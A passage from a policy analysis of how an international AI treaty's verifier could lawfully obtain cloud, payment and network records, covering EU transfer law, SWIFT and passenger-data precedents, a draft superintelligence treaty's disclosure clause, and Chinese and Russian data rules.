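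That phrase comes from the cybersecurity director's judgement, parts of which other interviewees disputed. A software engineer thought it "futile" to try to tell agents from people by technical traces, because both use the same devices and connections. A security engineer said that years of work on automatically detecting unusual behaviour had "never really succeeded", and that lists of known attack patterns had worked better.

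The hardware argument is also weaker than it seems. Eight chips fit in one standard server, so one of the shell companies could rent a machine or two, install a freely downloadable model and send its requests to an address that would not be on any list of known endpoints. The proposal works best against a program whose staff want the strongest commercial models and have not considered that they might be monitored.

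Part of the proposal relies on public sources such as passive DNS archives, which record past domain-name lookups. These archives usually show that somebody looked up a name and which address it led to, but not who looked it up. To learn which customer contacted the endpoint, the verifier needs the resolver's logs or flow records, which are not public.

They do not work out whether European law would allow operators to analyse those records in aggregate. The case law points to two possibilities. First, an operator may make traffic data anonymous, so it could probably publish, for example, how many business customers contact known endpoints around the clock. The count would have to be large enough that nobody could recognise a customer in it. It would help the verifier learn how common innocent round-the-clock use is, but it would not reveal the invented program, which would add only one or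 two customers to the total.

The other possibility is the automated analysis that the Court accepted in 2020. French law lets the intelligence services have operators run algorithms over everyone's connection data to find signs of terrorism, and in 2024 France extended this to foreign interference for a trial period. The Court allows such analysis only while the state faces a serious and genuine threat to national security, for a limited time and under independent review. The criteria must be specific and reliable, and a person must check each match before the authorities act on it. In *Privacy International*, decided on the same day as the 2020 ruling, the Court ruled out a British scheme under which carriers handed traffic data to the security services in bulk.

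A government that regarded a banned AI program as a serious security threat could try to use the French method on a verifier's behalf. Before finding the program, it would have to show a judge that the threat was genuine and state criteria that separate a banned agent from a customer-service chatbot. Such criteria would be very hard to write, because Bollinger and colleagues found that volume is an unreliable signal. The matches would go to the national service, which would decide what to tell the verifier. In the United States, a carrier could volunteer aggregate counts to a verifier, as it could other non-content records.

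The cloud provider is better placed than the carriers to run such a test. It knows who rents each server, how the customer pays and where the traffic goes, and it can compare these facts without collecting anything new. The EU's special rules on traffic data bind communications operators and generally do not cover server rental. General privacy law protects individuals more than it protects shell companies. A provider could search for customers that have no visible business and contact model endpoints day and night, then examine each match by hand. It would still need a legal basis to give the verifier the customers' names.

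## What European law demands before data goes to a foreign body: the SWIFT and passenger-data agreements

A cloud provider in the EU that wants to name a suspicious customer to an AI verifier needs a legal basis for disclosing the name, and it must also follow the EU's rules on sending personal data to other countries and international organisations. Those rules would cover a verifier founded by treaty even if its offices were in Vienna, because it would be an international organisation. Two disputes have tested what the EU will accept, one over the US Treasury's reading of European payment messages and the other over an EU plan to send airline booking data to Canada.

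### How the US Treasury came to read European payments

SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, is a Belgian cooperative. In 2001 it kept one copy of every message in the Netherlands and another in Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and began serving subpoenas on the Virginia data centre, which did not require a judge's approval. SWIFT complied, and because the centre held every message, the Treasury also received the names, account numbers, dates and amounts for payments between European banks.

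The New York Times disclosed the programme in June 2006. Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian data-protection law, and a joint committee of the EU's national privacy regulators reached a similar conclusion that November. In 2007 the Treasury promised to use the data only against terrorism, and the EU later sent a French judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, to check that it kept that promise.

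SWIFT then reorganised its computer centres, and from the beginning of 2010 it stored messages between European banks only in Europe. The subpoenas no longer covered them, so the Treasury needed the EU's consent. Ministers signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such deals. Parliament rejected the agreement on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. Opponents objected to bulk transfers and to Europeans' weak legal remedies in the United States.

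The governments negotiated again, and this time Parliament insisted that Europol be able to block transfers, according to Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*. Parliament consented on 8 July 2010, and the agreement entered into force on 1 August, according to the European Commission.

### From request to search

The Treasury still begins with a subpoena to SWIFT. It must specify the categories of message it wants, explain why it needs them to fight terrorism, and keep the request as narrow as possible. It may not ask for data on payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme for ordinary euro transfers. Europol receives a copy and checks these points, and the request binds SWIFT only after Europol confirms it. SWIFT then sends whole categories of messages, nearly all about people who are not under suspicion.

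US Treasury analysts may open only messages that match a search. Before each search, they must record existing evidence that gives reason to believe the subject is linked to terrorism or its financing. The agreement forbids data mining, so analysts can't use software to look for unusual patterns in the messages. Independent overseers, one of whom the European Commission appoints with American consent, can watch searches as they happen, block them or ask for more justification.

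The Treasury must delete messages within five years of receiving them unless a search has extracted them. It may keep extracted messages for as long as a specific investigation or prosecution requires. It may pass extracted information to authorities in other countries and to "appropriate international bodies", but only as leads about terrorism. It normally needs the consent of the member state concerned before sharing information about an EU citizen or resident with a non-EU country.

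A verifier could use most of this procedure if it already had a name to search for. In the invented case, it could show its evidence about the two shell companies and search for their payments. It could not use the data to discover the companies, because the agreement forbids the pattern searches this would require. SWIFT was also a single company that held nearly all the relevant messages, whereas a verifier would need similar arrangements with platforms, carriers and cloud providers.

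### What the joint reviews counted

EU and US officials jointly review the SWIFT agreement every few years and must check a random sample of searches. The third review counted about 22,800 searches in the 17 months to February 2014, or about 1,340 a month. Reviews also count leads, the results that the Treasury passes to investigators. Leads rose from 8,998 in one review period to 70,991 in the next (2016 to 2018), according to EU Reporter. There were more than 58,000 from 2019 to 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*.

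The European Commission says that the monthly average of leads fell from 2,232 to 1,631 between the last two of these periods, largely because of the pandemic. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own total, since 70,991 leads over 35 months come to about 2,030 a month. Almost half of the most recent leads went to Europol and EU member states. This explains much of the programme's support in Europe, because governments there receive intelligence from data they could not easily analyse themselves.

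These totals do not show how many of the leads were useful. For the second review, in 2012, the Treasury supplied 15 examples of investigations in which the data had been critical, according to the European Commission (2013). The Treasury chose those examples itself. Wahl notes in *Evaluation of the EU-US Agreement on Tracing Terrorist Financing* that after the fifth review the Commission was still asking member states to give regular feedback on the leads they received. The Commission also wanted European and American authorities to cooperate better on deciding whether the Treasury still needed the messages it had extracted.

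Critics have focused on Europol's check of the American requests. Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, made up of national data-protection officials, inspected this check in late 2010. It found that the written requests were nearly identical and too abstract to judge against the agreement's conditions, yet Europol had approved all of them. American officials had given some of the explanation orally, on condition that nobody took notes. In 2014 the US Treasury refused to let even the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, read one of the supervisory body's reports.

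Parliament called for the agreement's suspension in October 2013, after the press, citing documents from Edward Snowden, reported that the US National Security Agency had tapped SWIFT directly. The Commission said it had found no breach and kept the agreement in force. It was also satisfied with the safeguards in its later reviews, though these rely heavily on what the Treasury shows the reviewers. The overseers do have the power to block a search, which would be worth copying. Europol's role is a poor model, because an agency that benefits from the data has little reason to refuse a request.

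### The Court's conditions for passenger data

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, with the itinerary, contact and payment details, and sometimes a meal order that suggests the traveller's religion. In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement to give a Canadian authority these records for every air passenger from the EU. According to RPLT's *European Court of Justice opinion*, Canada could keep the records for five years and pass them to other authorities, including foreign ones, to fight terrorism and serious transnational crime.

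Parliament asked the Court of Justice to check the EU's passenger-data agreement with Canada instead of approving it. In Opinion 1/15 of 26 July 2017, the Court found that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood. A negative opinion prevents an agreement from entering into force until either the agreement or the EU treaties it conflicts with are revised (Associated Press, *EU court*, 2017). The EU and Canada did not sign a new text until 2024.

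The Court accepted the transfer of every passenger's data in principle, and CJEU's *Press Release No 84/17* (2017) calls systematic transfer, retention and use "in essence, permissible". Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU Declares EU/Canada PNR Agreement Invalid* reproduces the Court's reasoning that every passenger must pass Canada's border checks, and the records make those checks quicker and easier. The records are therefore connected to the agreement's purpose until the passenger leaves Canada. After that, Canada has no reason to keep the records of passengers who showed no sign of being a risk.

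The Court required a valid agreement to do all of the following:

- List the data clearly and precisely. Open-ended headings such as "general remarks" were too vague.
- Exclude sensitive data, such as those that reveal religion, political opinions or health.
- Use only specific, reliable and non-discriminatory criteria for automated analysis, and compare the records only with databases that Canada uses against terrorism and serious transnational crime.
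- Tie any use of the records after the passenger's arrival, and any disclosure to other authorities, to objective criteria, with prior approval by a court or independent body except in urgent cases.
- Limit storage after departure to passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk. For them, five years is acceptable.
- Allow disclosure to another country only if that country has an equivalent agreement with the EU, or if the Commission has formally found that its receiving authorities protect data adequately.
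- Notify passengers individually when authorities use or disclose their records in these ways, once this can no longer harm an investigation.
- Put an independent authority in charge of supervision.

Kuner (2017), in *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements*, considered this the Court's most significant ruling on international data protection since 2015. Jan Philipp Albrecht, then a Green member of the European Parliament, argued in Greens/EFA's *Passenger data agreements need to be revised* that it had implications for every agreement the EU had already concluded. The SWIFT agreement would have trouble meeting these conditions, because the Treasury keeps unsearched messages about everyone for up to five years and no court approves its searches in advance. The Court has never ruled on that agreement, but copying it for a verifier would carry considerable legal risk.

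### Transfers under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governs what companies and most public authorities may send abroad, but it protects only data about people. It covers the name of a shell company's director and the log-in details of an individual account, but usually not the shell company's name. A company needs an ordinary legal basis for the disclosure and one of the following routes for the transfer.

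Under Article 45 the Commission may decide that a country, a sector within it or an international organisation gives data an "essentially equivalent" level of protection, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. This adequacy decision lets data flow without further permission. The Commission looks at the recipient's laws, independent supervision, remedies for individuals and rules for passing data on. In July 2025 it adopted the first such decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation. A verifier could apply for one too, but the patent office mostly receives data from people who want a patent and does not investigate anyone.

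Article 46 of the GDPR allows transfers with "appropriate safeguards". For companies, these are usually the Commission's standard contract clauses. Public bodies can use a legally binding instrument between themselves, which would suit a verifier best because the verifier's founding agreement could contain the safeguards. They can also use a non-binding administrative arrangement if a data-protection authority approves it. Financial regulators have used one since 2019 to exchange data with counterparts outside Europe. Article 47 covers the internal rules of corporate groups, so a verifier could not use it.

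Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although a company may still have another ground for the transfer. The article mentions only orders from third countries, not international organisations, but a verifier's order would also have no binding force in Europe without an agreement. The EU's Data Act has a comparable rule for cloud providers and non-personal data, so a cloud provider could not assume that it was free to answer a foreign government's demand for the shell companies' corporate records.

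Article 49 lists exceptions for specific situations, and the relevant one here covers important public interests that EU or member-state law recognises. If the EU or a member state joined the agreement, it could probably argue that checking compliance was such an interest. But data-protection authorities read the exceptions narrowly and do not accept them as the basis for regular, large-scale transfers. The exception might cover one disclosure about the 400 accounts, but would be unlikely to cover a monthly feed of log-in records.

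A separate directive covers transfers by police forces, and it normally requires the foreign recipient to be a crime-fighting authority. A treaty inspectorate would not obviously qualify, which weakens the plan of obtaining records through a friendly country's police. The GDPR does not cover national security, so a European intelligence service could share its own findings with a verifier. But EU law still applies when a government orders companies to supply data, as the Court held in *La Quadrature du Net*.

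### What *Schrems II* adds

The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems twice persuaded the Court of Justice to strike down arrangements for sending data to the United States. The Court struck down the Safe Harbor framework in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in 2020, both because of American surveillance practices, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). In the 2020 judgment, *Schrems II*, it found that US intelligence programmes collected more data than was strictly necessary and that Europeans could not challenge them before an independent court.

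The same judgment affects every other country, because the Court also ruled on standard contract clauses. It upheld them, but a contract does not bind the recipient's government. The exporter must therefore check whether the destination's law and practice undermine the protection the contract promises. If they do, the exporter must add effective safeguards or stop the transfer. If it does neither, the regulator must intervene.

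In May 2025 the Irish data-protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that Chinese law gave the data equivalent protection. TikTok is contesting the decision. The regulator counted access from China as a transfer even though the data were stored elsewhere, so a verifier could not avoid the transfer rules by keeping its servers in Europe and letting member governments elsewhere log in.

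Transfers to the United States now rest on a third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission approved on 10 July 2023. On 3 September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. The judges held that US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval if a court can review the collection afterwards, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. The new Data Protection Review Court in the US Justice Department carries out this review.

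Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington. Even if the framework survives, it will not help a verifier much, because it covers American companies that have signed up to its principles, and neither an international inspectorate nor an American intelligence agency can sign up.

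### The pending amendments

The EU is also amending the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on a Commission proposal to simplify the EU's data rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They cannot negotiate with Parliament until it adopts its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and it had not done so by late October.

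The change that matters most to a verifier concerns coded data, in which a number replaces the person's name. The Commission had wanted to redefine personal data according to what each holder can find out. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR Update* reports that the EU's data-protection authorities opposed this in February as a "red line". The member states have kept the existing definition and proposed a new Article 25a, described in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The same record could be personal data for the company that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports critics' warnings that user IDs and network addresses would then regularly fall outside the GDPR.

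On that reading, a social network might send a verifier coded records of the 400 accounts' log-in times, which would be enough to show that the accounts act together, without making a restricted transfer. But a verifier exists to find out who runs the accounts, and the more records it combines, the better it can identify people. Its members would also include states with police forces and intelligence services. A regulator could easily conclude that the verifier has reasonable means of identifying people and that the GDPR therefore applies.

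Another provision would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data to develop and use AI. It concerns the legal basis for using data and would not change the rules on transfers abroad.

A German request could be a better precedent for a verifier. In its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Germany asks that governments remain able to exchange tax data automatically with countries outside the EU, and it is open to a special rule for this based on existing multilateral tax agreements. These exchanges cover millions of account holders each year, most of whom are not suspected of anything. If legislators wrote such a rule, the parties to an AI agreement could ask for a similar one, but it would have to survive review under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the passenger agreement did not.

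### A verifier's agreement, clause by clause

The conditions in Opinion 1/15 are the closest thing to a checklist for an agreement between the EU and a verifier. The table applies them to the invented case, in which the verifier wants log-in records, payment records and server contracts.

| Clause | What it would have to provide | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Named fields only, such as sign-up address, log-in time, payer, payee and server customer | The list will date quickly as agents change |
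| Sensitive data | No posts or messages, and no fields that reveal beliefs or health | Membership of a political group can reveal opinions without any post |
| Automated analysis | Published or independently tested criteria, and a human check of each match | Nobody has reliable criteria for a banned agent |
| Access | Approval of each request by a court or independent panel | Few, if the verifier has evidence about a named target |
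| Storage | Early deletion of records that match nothing | The verifier loses the history it may need later |
| Disclosure to members | Only to states with an equivalent EU agreement or an adequacy decision for the receiving authority | Excludes most members, including China |
| Notification | A notice to each person affected, delayed while it would harm the inquiry | The person may work for the government under suspicion |
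| Supervision | An independent authority with access to the verifier's files | Members may not want outsiders to see intelligence |

A verification body could meet the requirements for a list of data fields and a panel of judges with drafting and money. But the Court's reason for allowing bulk access does not apply to a verifier. Travellers to Canada are about to face a border check, so their records serve a purpose connected with them, whereas customers of a European cloud company have done nothing that connects them with an AI agreement. The verifier would do better to request the records of particular customers when it has some evidence about them than to request everyone's.

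That would leave the verification body without a way to find unknown programs, and the Court has made automated searching harder since 2017. In a 2022 judgment on the EU's own passenger-data law, it ruled out self-learning systems that change their criteria without human intervention, so investigators must set the criteria in advance. The search suggested for network records, in which the cloud provider checks its own customers, could meet this rule if a person wrote the criteria.

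The Court accepted extensive interference with privacy to fight terrorism and serious transnational crime, but compliance with an AI agreement does not yet have the same standing and may be disputed as a justification. The EU would have a much stronger case if the parties described the banned systems as a threat to public security and made building or running them a serious crime. An agreement with lower stakes, such as a duty to register large models, would probably not justify access to the bank records of people under no suspicion.

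### A body that passes everything to Washington and Beijing

The other clauses are of little use without the one on disclosure to members, and one draft treaty directly conflicts with that clause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and research. A technical body would collect declarations, reports and inspection results. Under Article X, the body would have to give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, and it "does not filter or withhold" anything from them.

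The drafters chose this because each power will want to judge the other's compliance from its own analysis, and would suspect an international staff of hiding something if that staff chose what to forward. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore leaves independent verification to the members of an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of these two countries.

Suppose the EU joins such an agreement and a cloud company in Frankfurt reports that a shell company rents servers for a suspected program. The report names the woman who signed the contract and gives the IP addresses she logged in from. She lives in Lyon and may know nothing about the program. Under Article X, her name goes to the American and Chinese governments.

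EU law would treat this as two transfers, one from the company to the technical body and one from the body to each government. The founding agreement could supply the safeguards for the first. The second would fail the condition in Opinion 1/15 for both China and the United States. China has no adequacy decision and no agreement of this kind with the EU. The EU–US framework covers companies, not the American intelligence agencies that would receive the file, and the existing agreements on terrorism and crime serve other purposes. If Parliament or a member state asked for an opinion, the Court would very probably find that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted. France or Germany could not avoid this by signing without the EU, because the GDPR would still bind the company in Frankfurt.

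The draft's confidentiality clauses don't meet the European objection, because they protect information from outsiders and the objection is to the two main recipients, the United States and China. The clauses require the technical body to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets, and reports on research must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The commentary suggests borrowing the intelligence services' rule that nobody passes on shared information without the consent of the agency that supplied it. That rule would solve much of the problem, but the body cannot follow it because it may withhold nothing from either country.

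American law also restricts sending data to China, though with a different aim. The Justice Department rule that restricts brokers' bulk sales (28 CFR Part 202) took effect on 8 April 2025 and was still in the code in July 2026. It also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*.

The rule applies to financial data on more than 10,000 Americans within 12 months, and to combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as account names linked to network addresses, on more than 100,000. The 400 accounts and two shell companies would be far below either threshold, although a regular feed from a large platform would soon exceed them. The rule has no minimum for certain data about federal employees and sensitive government sites. It also covers coded or encrypted records, which makes it stricter on this point than the change to the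 GDPR that EU governments want.

The ban is also aimed at commercial dealings, so it might not cover a company that handed over records free of charge under a legal duty. If it did, the exemption for international agreements could still apply. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) lists that exemption and another for official US government business. If the United States joined the draft agreement, Article X would itself authorise the body to send American records to Beijing.

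Part 202, the American rule written specifically to keep data from China, would be easier to set aside for the treaty than Europe's general privacy law. The Justice Department made the rule by regulation and left room for agreements that a president might sign. The EU's conditions come from its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which no treaty the EU concludes can override. Washington may still refuse for political reasons, and other American laws, such as the one that keeps suspicious-activity reports secret, have no general exemption for international agreements.

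The simplest repair negotiators could try is to exclude European personal data from Article X. The body would then forward company names, server addresses and traffic volumes but withhold people's names. Washington and Beijing would get most of what they need to suspect the shell company, but they could not check the body's conclusion about who controls it. A program could also evade them by using European providers and individuals as its front.

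Alternatively, an office inside the EU could keep the records and answer the two powers' questions by hit/no-hit matching. A European judge would approve any further disclosure, as Opinion 1/15 requires. American and Chinese officials would then have to trust the office to search honestly, and Article X was written to avoid that kind of trust. They could test the office's honesty by asking about decoy accounts they had secretly opened.

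The EU could also make an agreement with China that covered only these records, perhaps with inspectors reading them under supervision in a European building and taking no copies. This would formally meet the Court's condition if China accepted independent supervision of how its officials later used the information and gave the woman in Lyon an effective way to complain. The Court would look at whether those promises held in practice, and the TikTok decision suggests that a European regulator would doubt it. A similar agreement with the United States would be easier to reach, but China would have a good reason not to sign the treaty if the United States could see European records and it could not.

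## Closed national internets: China, Russia and the evidence from North Korea

European and American rules limit what a company may send to a verifier, but the company can often find a legal basis, and an independent court can settle a dispute. In version B of the invented case, every record is with a domestic company that answers to the government under suspicion. China and Russia are the major powers closest to this situation. Three obstacles separate their records from an outsider:

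- Both states block foreign platforms, so most of their residents use domestic services and leave their footprint only there.
- Both restrict what companies may send abroad, so a company that has a record may not be free to share it.
- Both can filter or cut the links between their networks and the rest of the world, so foreign carriers may see little of the traffic or none.

The parties to an AI agreement could lift the legal restrictions with a short treaty provision. The effects of blocking are harder to undo, because a foreign platform has no log-in records for people who were never able to use it.

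### Domestic services keep good records

China's filtering system, known abroad as the Great Firewall, blocks Google, Facebook, X, YouTube and WhatsApp, so Chinese users turn to domestic services such as WeChat and Weibo. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 requires these services to check their users' real identities and keep network logs for at least six months. A Chinese social network therefore probably has a record of who opened each of the 400 accounts, whereas an American one may have only an e-mail address. Chinese police and security agencies can demand these records, and companies must cooperate.

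Foreign companies in China often keep their records with a local partner. Since 2018, Apple has stored its mainland users' iCloud data with a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Chinese companies also operate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in mainland China. If one of the shell companies rented its servers from either service there, the Chinese operator would hold the customer file.

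China's blocking of foreign sites has gaps. GitHub normally works there, and Chinese developers use it heavily because so much shared software is hosted on it. Many people also use virtual private networks to reach blocked sites. A careless AI program would probably leave some records abroad, but it could avoid GitHub by hosting its code on a Chinese site such as Gitee.

### China's ban on answering foreign investigators

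China passed its International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law in October 2018, seven months after the American CLOUD Act. Article 4 forbids anyone in China to give evidence or assistance in a foreign criminal case without the Chinese authorities' consent. If a verifier worked through a friendly police force, the police would have to send their request to the Chinese government, which may refuse if it believes that answering would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

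The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, extends the ban to every kind of data. Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the principles of equality and reciprocity. It also forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without the authorities' approval (translation in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021).

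The rule also binds multinational companies with operations in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000 (Clifford Chance, *PRC data security law a new milestone in data legislation*, 2021). Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classes Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from obeying foreign demands.

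Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies the same ban to personal information. Fines under this law can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover. Article 42 lets the internet regulator put foreign organisations on a public list if they harm Chinese citizens' privacy or China's national security, and then restrict or forbid the transfer of personal information to them. A verifier that accused China of a breach could be put on that list.

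It is unclear whether these articles apply to a verifier, since an international inspectorate is not a foreign court and may not be a law enforcement body. A Chinese company would be unlikely to risk its licence by assuming that they don't. The rules for banks are clearer. Under the revised anti-money-laundering law, in force since January 2025, if a foreign state or organisation directly demands customer records from a bank, outside the principles of reciprocity and consultation, the bank must refuse and report the demand to its regulators. The shell companies' banks would therefore have to tell the government about the verifier's request.

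If China joined the agreement, its authorities would have a lawful reason to release the records, whether or not Article 36 still required their approval. The Chinese law firm Han Kun reads the article as requiring approval only where no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocity applies. The translated text does not clearly say this, because the sentence on approval contains no exception for treaties. If the authorities refused despite the treaty, they would be making a political choice, and the other parties could treat it as one.

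### Ordinary exports of data

Separate rules apply to companies that send data abroad for other reasons. According to Han Kun, Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecoms companies, to store personal information and "important data" in China and pass a security assessment before exporting any. The rules for other companies, which the internet regulator relaxed in March 2024, now depend mainly on how many people's data the company has exported since the start of the year.

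| Data exported since 1 January | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three procedures below |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Sign the regulator's standard contract or obtain certification |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Sign the regulator's standard contract or obtain certification |
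| Larger amounts of either kind | Pass a government security assessment |
| Any "important data" | Pass a government security assessment |

Rules for the certification option took effect in January 2026. The log-in records of 400 accounts would be too few to require a procedure, but the social network would still need a legal basis and, often, each user's separate consent. Individuals' payment records count as sensitive, so even a small file would need the contract or certification.

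The category of important data gives the government much more control. It covers data whose leak could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Under the 2024 rules, a company has to treat its data as important only if the authorities have notified it or published a description that covers the data. A government that wanted to protect a covert program could therefore designate the program's records as important data after the verifier showed interest in them.

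Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law also lets companies follow the conditions for sending personal information abroad in a treaty China has joined, instead of the law's own. Negotiators could use this to authorise transfers to a verifier. European law has no equally simple mechanism, because a treaty there must still satisfy the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Russia's network closes in stages

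Russia let foreign platforms operate freely for much longer than China did. Its data localisation law, which took effect in September 2015, requires companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to store it in databases in Russia. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, had LinkedIn blocked in 2016 for failing to comply. The law did not originally forbid companies from keeping another copy abroad, but since July 2025 they may no longer use foreign databases when they first collect the data.

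After storing personal data in Russia, companies can still export it, but since March 2023 they have had to notify Roskomnadzor first, and it may restrict or forbid the transfer. Russian telecoms companies must also keep the content of communications for up to six months and traffic data for three years. The traffic data includes the destinations and times of communications, which European operators often cannot keep. The FSB, the domestic security service, can access operators' systems directly.

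Russia's "sovereign internet" law of 2019 requires internet providers to install filtering equipment that the state supplies and Roskomnadzor controls remotely. If the authorities declare a threat to the network, Roskomnadzor can take over the routing of traffic. The law also established a national system for looking up domain names, so that Russian sites could keep working without foreign servers. When Roskomnadzor used the equipment to slow Twitter in March 2021, it also disrupted unrelated sites whose addresses contained "t.co", Twitter's short web address. In December 2024 the regulator cut users in Dagestan and neighbouring regions off from many foreign services for about a day as an exercise.

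Russia's restrictions increased sharply in 2025. From May, regional authorities repeatedly shut down mobile internet, and in September the government published a list of approved domestic services that would keep working during shutdowns. In August Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. In February 2026 it blocked WhatsApp and slowed Telegram, while the state promoted Max, a Russian messaging service that sellers must pre-install on new phones. New rules for taking central control of the network came into force in March 2026.

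Each step moves more of the records to companies that answer only to Moscow. Two Russians who organised a banned program on WhatsApp in 2024 would have left subscriber records with Meta, an American company, but if they use Max instead, Meta gets no records.

Outsiders can often tell when a state filters or cuts its links. Networks announce their routes publicly, and researchers can test from abroad whether connections get through. On 20 August 2025, researchers who monitor the Great Firewall measured a disruption of about 74 minutes to encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world. They could not tell whether it was a test or a mistake. A verifier could use such measurements to detect that a link has closed and ask for an explanation, but not to learn about the programs that keep running behind it.

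Cutting all foreign internet links would hurt China and Russia because both economies depend on foreign trade. Russia would also find it harder to disconnect, since many of its operators have their own links abroad, whereas China channels its traffic through a few state-owned carriers. A verifier is more likely to face a country that stays connected but keeps one government program off those connections.

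### The governments' reasons

China presents its data law as protection. According to Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), its declared purposes include data security, the development and use of data, the rights of individuals and organisations, and national sovereignty. Chinese officials can also cite the CLOUD Act's reach abroad to justify Article 36, which protects data in China from similar demands by any foreign government.

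The Russian lawmakers who proposed the sovereign-internet law said it was a response to the aggressive character of the 2018 US cyber strategy. Officials have justified the mobile shutdowns as a defence against Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks to navigate. They say the messaging restrictions are a response to fraud, terrorism and the foreign companies' refusal to obey Russian law.

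Some of these concerns are real. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed extensive American spying on foreign networks, and Ukraine used Russian mobile networks in its drone attack on air bases in June 2025. But the same measures also help both governments control what citizens read and say. The threat of drones is a better explanation for a shutdown near an air base than for pressure to use a state-backed messenger.

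Western countries have blocking rules too, including the GDPR's article on foreign orders, the Stored Communications Act and the US bulk-data rule. A 1968 French law forbids companies to provide economic or technical documents for foreign proceedings outside treaty channels.

Western limits differ from Chinese and Russian ones mainly in who decides and whom they restrain. A European company can challenge a regulator's decision in court, and the Court of Justice has repeatedly struck down European surveillance laws and agreements. An American provider may volunteer non-content records to a verifier without anyone's approval. In China, an official decides whether a company may answer a request, and Article 36 sets no deadline and no criteria beyond law, treaties and reciprocity. The Chinese and Russian rules also keep data from foreigners while leaving it open to the state's own security services.

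This comparison is limited, as Chinese negotiators would quickly point out, because a secret American program on classified government networks would be about as hard to observe through company records as one in China. The EU's AI Act and the draft certification scheme by Trager and colleagues both exempt military systems. The main difference between the two countries is that if an American agency bought ordinary cloud services for a secret program, private companies, journalists or courts could reveal it.

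### What remains visible from abroad

A program in a closed country still leaves a foreign record whenever it uses something foreign.

| Foreign trace | Who has the record | What it can show | When there is no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers rented abroad | Cloud providers and carriers | Customer, payments, log-ins and traffic | The program runs on servers at home |
| Cross-border payments | Banks, SWIFT and FIUs | Payer, payee, date and amount | All suppliers accept local currency through local banks |
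| Cryptocurrency | Anyone, through the public ledger; exchanges for customers' names | Amounts, times and coded addresses | The program does not use it |
| Accounts on foreign platforms | The platforms | Sign-up details, network addresses and activity | The program uses domestic platforms |

The legal routes described so far can at least partly reach these records because their holders are in open countries. Financial intelligence from China is harder to get. As of mid-2025, mainland China's FIU did not belong to the Egmont Group and instead exchanged information under bilateral agreements.

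Accounts on foreign platforms can reveal a good deal about AI work. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, so they could train their own models on the answers. It said it had connected the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request data and shared infrastructure. This was one company's accusation against its competitors, but it shows how much a single data holder may be able to work out by combining its own log-in, payment and usage records. The companies left those records because they wanted something that only a foreign provider had.

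### How the UN investigated North Korea

North Korea is the best available test of what investigators can learn from these traces. Its residents generally use a domestic network separate from the internet, only a small group can reach the internet, and foreign investigators cannot enter the country. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and in 2009 it set up a Panel of Experts to report on violations.

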